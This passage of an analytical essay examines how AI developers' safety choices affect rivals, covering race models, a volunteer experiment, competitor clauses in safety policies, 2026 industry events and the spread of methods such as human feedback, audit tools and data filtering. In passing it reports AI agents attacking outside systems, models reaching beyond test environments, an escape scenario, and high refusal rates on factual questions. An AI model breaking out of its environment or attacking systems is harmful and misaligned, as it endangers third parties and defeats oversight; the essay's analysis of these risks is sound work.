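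Both papers find that more competitors tend to make the race worse. In Gan's calculations, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda says in the UChicago Harris summary that this is "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe and would give up its chance of the prize.

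This critical number of firms also determines whether giving firms more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the chance of disaster only when the number of firms is above that point. With fewer firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that restricted every developer's computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms and reduce it in a market with many.

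### When better safety research makes everyone faster

Slowing down is only one kind of safety work. Developer A might instead discover a technique that makes everybody's safety research more productive. If developers respond by going faster, they cancel part of the safety improvement. This is called risk compensation. Drivers do the same if they take corners faster because their car has better brakes.

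In Gan's model, suppose every developer's safety research becomes 25% more productive. If nobody changed speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But speed is now less dangerous, so developers raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the gain. If safety research becomes 50% more productive, the risk falls to 59%, instead of the 51% it would reach if nobody changed speed, so a third of the gain is lost. Over the range of improvements Gan tries, developers lose between 26% and 34% of the gain this way.

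A large gain remains in each case. Someone who values a new safety technique by assuming that developers won't change their speed should still reduce that estimate by roughly a third. Developers speeding up after a safety improvement doesn't by itself show that the improvement was worthless or harmful.

Gan gets a similar result when every developer must use 25% of its computing power for safety. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, even though developers put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

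Developers also race faster when they learn that safety research is less productive than they thought. If it were only three quarters as productive, a month's delay would improve safety less, developers would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would rise to 89%. So safety work could be worth more than its direct effect if it kept developers from concluding that caution was pointless.

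### How a country's caution can raise global risk

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country with a rival six months behind. The rival carries on with its own programme and learns from the leader's discoveries, but does not react strategically. Even without such a reaction, a cautious leader can make the world more dangerous.

One policy Gan considers is a risk ceiling, under which the leader slows down whenever its monthly hazard would exceed a limit. Another is a lag, under which its researchers may use only AI models from some months earlier. If the follower did not exist, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With the follower racing, both policies raise the global risk:

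| Leader's policy | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | Global risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Lag on models used for research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Steady slow pace with five times the safety research | 11% | 31% | 41% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable and dangerous. In a full-speed race, the leader usually finishes before the follower reaches that level, and in the main version of the model, this ends all danger. When the leader stalls just before the finish, the follower has time to reach the same dangerous level, and its safety research progresses only half as fast. The steady slow pace, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for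 safety, works much better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. But if the leader cuts capability research to 0.85%, the global risk rises again to 67%, almost all of it from the follower.

The harm disappears if the leader's success does not make the follower safe. When each country stays dangerous until it finishes for itself, the global risk is 99% in a full-speed race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the lag. So an argument that a careful leader must not slow down near the end depends on the leader being able to make its rivals safe once it finishes.

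### Can fear of catastrophe hold everyone back?

So far, developers have had to choose a speed without knowing how the others would respond. If they can watch one another and change course, a serious enough danger may lead them all to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. Development creates a hazard that could wipe out both, but a firm that stops keeps earning money from its existing technology. Suppose continuing would raise a firm's profits by 8% a month and the hazard is 10% a month. Each firm would then want to stop if the other had stopped. But if the other is still racing, stopping leaves the hazard in place and the firm loses its position.

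If each firm can see at once when the other stops, they will solve this problem. A firm that stops once the danger outweighs the added profit knows that its rival will see this, find itself alone with the danger, and stop too. Competition may still carry the technology further than a single firm would take it, but only up to a limit.

This solution can fail if news that one firm has stopped takes too long to reach the other, in which case both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection does not always help. With moderate trust, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because each loses little by waiting.

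*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger begins when capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

If both firms slow to the speed of safety knowledge, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the hazard. If only one slows, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes:

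- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is between the two amounts, they may all race or all keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival does not.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. In one case with a hazard of 0.9, between those lines, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. It therefore races, although both firms would earn more if they both slowed to the pace of safety knowledge.

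Faster safety progress makes restraint easier in this model. If safety knowledge advances at 90% of top speed, the dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with it give up very little. This is the opposite of Gan's risk compensation. In Gan's model, safety research makes a given speed less dangerous, so developers can risk going faster, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the speed developers can reach without any danger, so they have less reason to exceed it. Real safety research probably does some of each. Neither model covers a technique that A keeps to itself, which would make A's systems safer without changing the danger for B and C.

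Greater danger does not encourage restraint in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when the risk of catastrophe is higher, developers deploy AI at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. The winner takes almost everything, but a catastrophe would hit every developer, so staying out protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms still have a profitable business after they stop. A rival's reaction may therefore depend less on how dangerous it thinks AI is than on whether it expects to have anything left if it comes second.

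The models also seem to disagree about openness, because they consider different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information intensifies the race because learning how strong a rival is can give a firm a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can stop because they learn that a rival has stopped, which removes a reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies delay releasing new models, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

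Even a well-monitored pause can become harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model of two countries, computing power keeps growing while both pause development. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years of pause it would need less than six. The countries therefore need closer and closer monitoring, and in Gan's example the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

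### How large a reaction cancels A's work?

The race models don't settle which way rivals will react, but we can calculate how strong a reaction would cancel the gain from A's safety work. If A, B and C start with their original risks of 20%, 20% and 30%, and A halves its risk to 10%, the chance of survival rises from 44.8% to 50.4%. That is an increase by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so B and C would cancel the gain if their reaction divided their joint chance of staying safe by 1.125.

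If B and C both became more reckless to the same degree, A's gain would be cancelled once B's risk rose from 20% to 24.6% and C's from 30% to 34.0%. Both increases are modest, and an outsider would find either one hard to detect. Even a one in five chance that C's risk jumps to 50% in response would lower the chance of survival by 2.9 percentage points on average, about half of A's gain.

The same sensitivity increases A's gain if its rivals follow its example. If C's risk fell by 7.8 points, to 22.2%, A's gain would double from 5.6 points to 11.2. But if C alone reacts by cutting corners, and its risk rises by 7.8 points, to 37.8%, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.622, or 44.8%, which is no higher than before A halved its own risk.

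## How do developers in fact respond to one another's safety choices?

Nobody can observe changes in the risk a developer poses, so the evidence on how developers react to one another is indirect. It comes from volunteers playing the role of AI companies, from passages about competitors in company safety policies, and from what developers said and did in the autumn of 2026.

Much of the evidence leaves the cause unclear. If developers A and B both tighten their safeguards in the same week, B may be following A, or both may be reacting to the same accident, law or newspaper story. The evidence that B is responding to A is stronger when B names A's choice as its reason, and stronger still when B then makes a sacrifice it would otherwise have avoided.

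### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round both chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned units of money, with 100 units worth £2:

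| Participant's choice | Earnings if the rival chooses Safe | Earnings if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

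These payoffs make it very tempting to choose Unsafe occasionally. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 units. But if both players in that group choose Unsafe every round, each can expect fewer than seven units.

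From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

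They then looked for other patterns in the data and found that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the round before. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that participants responded to their rivals. Part of the pattern may exist only because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the estimate fell by more than half and was only borderline statistically significant.

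The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded participants' first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did.

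The experiment can't show that competition made anyone careless, because no participant developed the technology without a rival. It also differs from the AI race. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Participants saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which companies can't do. They played for a few pounds over about twenty minutes. The results make it plausible that people copy a rival's carelessness, but they don't show how strongly a company would.

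### Permission to relax

Some companies have put their response to rivals in writing. The large developers publish safety policies that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed these policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit. Of the 13 organisations with a published policy in October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first three had the clearest wording:

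| Developer and version | When the clause applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its own required safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
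| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust the level of security it recommends for its own model |

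Anthropic's clause used to be much narrower. Under its first policy, in 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. It adopted the broader version in October 2024. OpenAI's first policy had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025 and seems to have kept it, since The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post, still criticised it in September 2026. Google DeepMind moved slightly in the other direction. In February 2025 it warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line that September, but still maintained that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry uses them.

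In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision was still drawing criticism in November, when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited both the February decision and the company's race to build self-improving AI. The change shows that Anthropic was no longer willing to commit to pausing alone, but not that any particular act by a rival prompted the decision. It fits the view Amodei set out seven months later, that limits on the speed of progress need coordination across the industry.

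### Does a careless rival make safeguards pointless?

The reasoning behind these clauses is easiest to accept for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from B's model, A's refusal may prevent nothing. In the terms used earlier, A's failures would then overlap completely with B's, and A could relax its safeguards without making the world more dangerous.

The reasoning is much weaker when failures are independent. If A relaxes and its risk goes from 10% back to 20%, while B and C stay at 20% and 30%, total risk rises by 5.6 points. More than half of A's increase is therefore added to total risk, even with two fairly dangerous rivals. With a single rival, that rival's risk would have to reach 90% before nine tenths of A's increase made no difference to total risk.

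Williams and colleagues doubt that even misuse risk would stay the same. For that to happen, the attacker would have to know that the other model is less protected, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Each of these conditions can fail. An attacker may use the most famous model, or the one already open on the screen, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

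Accidents depend on how many people use a system. If B's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and A drops its own precautions, A's users are at risk as well as B's. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second such model could double the danger, and the two might increase it further by exchanging code and strategies after they escape.

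To use a clause properly, a company would also have to establish that a rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival is harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and can get the same protection in different ways. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards relative to its competitors'.

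Williams and colleagues worry most that standards could fall across the industry, suddenly or gradually. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each pose a 10% risk of their own, so the chance of survival is 72.9%. If A becomes careless and its risk doubles, survival falls to 64.8%. If B and C treat A's lapse as a reason to relax to almost the same level, survival falls to about 51%. A's carelessness then lowers survival by roughly 22 points instead of 8, and a safety team that prevented it would be worth correspondingly more.

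The gradual version can be harder to notice. If five developers each let their own risk rise from 1% to 2%, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, yet each can truthfully claim to have added less than a percentage point.

Other industries rarely accept this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Like the two people in Parfit's example who shoot the same man, each mine's owner could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

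These clauses are good evidence that several developers expected to take a rival's safeguards into account, mostly as a reason to loosen their own. The clauses may allow a company to do less when a rival is careless, but they don't oblige it to do more than it had already promised when a rival is especially careful. They don't establish whether any company has relaxed its safeguards for this reason. OpenAI has promised to announce such a change, which should at least make it visible if it happens there.

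### What followed the call to slow down

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the developer formerly called xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct.

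All three were plainly responding to a rival, Amodei, but only with statements. They also had other reasons to speak. Amodei's essay discussed the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress were calling for action less than two months before an election. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise it would all look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

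Some of the cooperation reported that week had started earlier. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed something similar in July, and CNN reported that his essay had prompted the talks, so it would be a mistake to credit them to Amodei's. The talks suggest that competitors will take up a rival's proposal when it would apply to all of them.

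The best evidence that one developer's safety choice changed another's is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. This access would include offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the commitment a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, though this would mean giving up some of its secrecy.

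On 16 November OpenAI did part of what Altman had promised by signing agreements with four independent assessors, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He also points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example probably helped, but nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done without it, because the accord gave OpenAI a separate reason to bring in evaluators.

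There is less sign that anyone slowed down. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Two months is a short time to judge a change of pace, and a comparison with the previous year can't show what Anthropic did after September. Still, the finding gives rivals little reason to believe that Anthropic has slowed and that they can safely do the same.

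Amodei's position on slowing down depends on competitors. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Raschka's comparison of public models put the lead at about three months, though it may be longer if unreleased models are counted. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which by his own reasoning he is unlikely to get unless China also slows down.

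### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's adopted name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese laboratories are not among them.

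The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

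Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and does not limit the speed of development. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is close to assuming that rivals' risks are fixed. Each company promises to reduce its own risk, but none of the four layers addresses the pressure that companies put on one another.

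In October the government's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Accord had set no dates, so in early December the task force agreed some with the signatories. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

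Six companies making the same promises in the Accord on the same day is poor evidence that any of them was responding to another, because the government brought them together and several had recently had the same kind of accident. Mascellino links the Accord's language about models breaking into other systems to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, each of which had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. The Accord could still affect how rivals behave, since a company that fears losing ground by spending more on audits may be more willing to spend it if its competitors have promised the same. Showing that this happened would require finding a signatory that would have refused to sign alone.

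The same problem will affect any evidence from the new deadlines. If all six companies hire auditors in December, it will be because they all agreed to. If one company went well beyond the agreed minimum after seeing a competitor do so, that would be much stronger evidence that developers respond to one another's safety choices.

### Testing time and release dates

Race models predict that a developer under pressure will test less and release sooner. This is hard to document, because a company that cuts a test short to beat a competitor has a strong incentive not to disclose it, and outsiders rarely know how long the company had planned to test.

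The reports from September 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Basu relays a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Competition may have been the reason, as the race models describe, but Basu doesn't indicate that a rival's plans played a part. Executives can also ignore warnings because they disagree with them, or because they want revenue that no competitor is threatening. The report is therefore evidence that a developer in a competitive market was careless, but it doesn't establish that competition was the cause.

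Caution is just as hard to attribute to a rival's conduct. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He gave safety as the reason and didn't mention rivals. The delay also concerned the company's finances rather than a model release. On the day Basu describes, OpenAI launched many new products, including a more independent personal assistant.

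Internal records could settle some of these cases. Suppose a company had scheduled eight weeks of tests, learned that a competitor was about to launch, and cut the schedule to three weeks the next day. An email citing the launch as the reason would come close to proving that it caused the cut. Without such an email, the dates would still suggest it, particularly if the company shortened its tests before several competitors' launches and not at other times. Evaluators with the access that Amodei has promised could collect such records.

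## Has one developer's safety work spread to others?

A developer can make its rivals safer if they adopt its safety methods, tools or policies. A spillover is the resulting change in a rival's own risk.

Suppose again that A, B and C's own risks are 20%, 20% and 30%. If A halves its risk and nobody copies the method, the chance of survival rises by 5.6 percentage points. If B also adopts the method and cuts its risk from 20% to 15%, the chance of survival rises to 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.7, or 53.55%, and A's work is worth 8.75 points. If C's risk falls by five points as well, the gain is 12.6 points, more than twice the gain when nobody copies A.

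When A decides whether to do the work, it doesn't know whether B will copy it. If B would do so with probability p, and its risk would then fall by s, the spillover adds an expected

p × s × (1 − a)(1 − c)

where a is A's risk after the work. At a 40% chance of adoption, B's five-point improvement adds 1.26 points to the value of A's work instead of 3.15. Only the part of the improvement that B would not have made anyway belongs in s.

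### How a safety method reaches a rival

A competitor can read a paper the day it comes out, but has to rebuild the method for its own models. Released software saves some of that work. Employees who change jobs take practical knowledge that isn't in the papers, but their old employer loses it. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning very powerful systems, joined Anthropic in May 2024, and Anthropic may have gained roughly what OpenAI lost.

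Companies can also copy each other's written policies or test each other's models, and a legislature can make one company's voluntary practice mandatory for all of them. A developer that sells a safe product at a profit takes away its rivals' excuse that safety is unaffordable. This should work better for AI than for ethically sourced coffee, because the customers themselves benefit from a system that does what they ask. But very few customers could check a technical argument that one company's models are aligned and another's are not, so most would have to trust an auditor or a regulator.

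Since B may copy A's practice or adopt it for reasons of its own, each case needs answers to five questions:

- Who did it first?
- Which other developers took it up?
- Do they name the source?
- Would they probably have come to it anyway?
- Did it lower their risk, or only change what they or their models do?

The last question is the hardest to answer because a company can publish a safety policy without changing how it tests its models, and a chatbot can become more polite while remaining just as dangerous.

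### Human feedback and written principles

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, jointly published a way to train a system on human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that earn a high score from that model. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

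OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, though GPT-3 was over 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and other leading developers, including Google, Meta and the main Chinese companies, used human feedback or closely related methods in their own chatbots.

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI's judgements replace many of the human ones. Two years later, DeepSeek named the method and cited Anthropic's paper in the report on its V3 model. OpenAI's researchers also discussed the method when they described their own technique for training models to reason about written safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish long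 documents on how their models should behave.

These methods spread widely, and the adopters credited the source. Some form of human feedback would almost certainly have appeared anyway, since academic researchers had trained systems on human judgements before 2017 and a chatbot that follows instructions is worth a lot of money. Written principles were a less obvious step, but every developer had a reason to look for something similar because they save the cost of human judges.

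The effect on catastrophic risk is much less clear. This training makes models refuse dangerous requests more often, but it also made them useful enough to sell, which brought more money into the AI race. DeepSeek described the main benefit of Constitutional AI as better performance on open-ended questions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute rated nine developers, gave DeepSeek a failing grade. A developer can evidently adopt a rival's alignment method because it improves the product and still neglect most other safety work.

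### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety policy tied to dangerous capabilities. It credited ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, with ideas and expertise. OpenAI published its own version in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

The order of publication and the similarity of the documents fit the idea that companies copied Anthropic, but governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and OpenAI was already working on one. California and the European Union later required the largest developers by law to produce such documents. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI,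 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published by mid-2026 to the approaching legal deadlines. Anthropic may deserve some credit for the laws too, because legislators had working examples to draw on, but nobody can say how much.

Written frameworks spread more easily than other safety work. xAI has a framework, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Even the better frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Four of the nine developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had still not published a full framework, although Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral had promised one in Seoul.

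Meta is a better case because it rose from sixth place to fourth in the ratings, and the reviewers praised its new framework for giving more detail on how it identifies risks. This is some evidence that a laggard improved. But developers get credit in the ratings just for publishing, so the higher place doesn't establish that Meta's models became less dangerous. Retreats can spread too. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

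### Tools for auditing models and looking inside them

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program for finding bad behaviour in AI models. One AI holds many long conversations with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the model's surroundings, and another AI scores the transcripts. Anthropic used it on 14 leading models, including its competitors'. The early users Anthropic named were research fellows, participants in a safety training programme and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Petri builds on UK AISI's free testing software.

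None of those early users was a rival developer. Petri can still help make rivals' models safer, because outsiders can run it on any model they can access and publish the faults they find. The model's developer then has to fix them. Automated auditing would have been developed without Anthropic, since any large developer or institute can build a similar tool, though perhaps not one that others could use for free.

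The evidence that developers copy one another is clearer in interpretability. A language model's internal activity at any moment mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a short list of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a kind of programming error. An independent group and Anthropic published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. The next year, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Both companies cited the earlier work.

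Then, in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders had spread within a year between direct competitors who acknowledged it, but there is little sign that this lowered risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have a broader doubt about relying on interpretability: "detection is not prevention". Rapid adoption by other researchers is not enough to justify a large value for s.

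### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the exercise as an example of how competitors can find dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests miss.

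The companies published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing up to 70% of them in one set of tests, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

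Here it is clear who influenced whom, because each company received information directly from the other, but there is still little evidence that this reduced risk. OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5, its next model, in several of the areas tested. But it launched GPT-5 only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. Stronger evidence would require a company to fix a fault that only the other's tests had found, and then retest the model.

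Cross-testing should be most valuable when the two companies miss different problems. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate answers containing mistakes they would make themselves, so the results call for caution, particularly if both companies use similar models to score them. The joint testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026 would make such exchanges routine.

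### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data makes it harder for users to get that information from the model. OpenAI was already filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of GPT-4o's training data in 2024. In August 2025 it used the same filters for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published.

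Two studies that month measured how well the approach works. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and other institutions trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and lost no general ability. The effect persisted when the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of material they had removed. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in a prompt. Anthropic's researchers reported a similar experiment on weapons of mass destruction. Filtering cut their model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, with no significant loss elsewhere.

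Moonshot did something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily through the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both.

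The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each model had three attempts at every task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% and the released model 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, compares these scores with 33.3% for Kimi K3, the previous model, and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek.

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The effect is weaker than the 2025 experiments might suggest, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge about making a pathogen is easier to separate from everything else a model needs.

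Moonshot's aim was also narrower than making the model harmless. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own test, it succeeded at least among open models, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version doesn't. But an attacker who wants an open model can download DeepSeek's instead. Because the developers' failures overlap in this way, the 9.5-point fall in Moonshot's score overstates what attackers lost.

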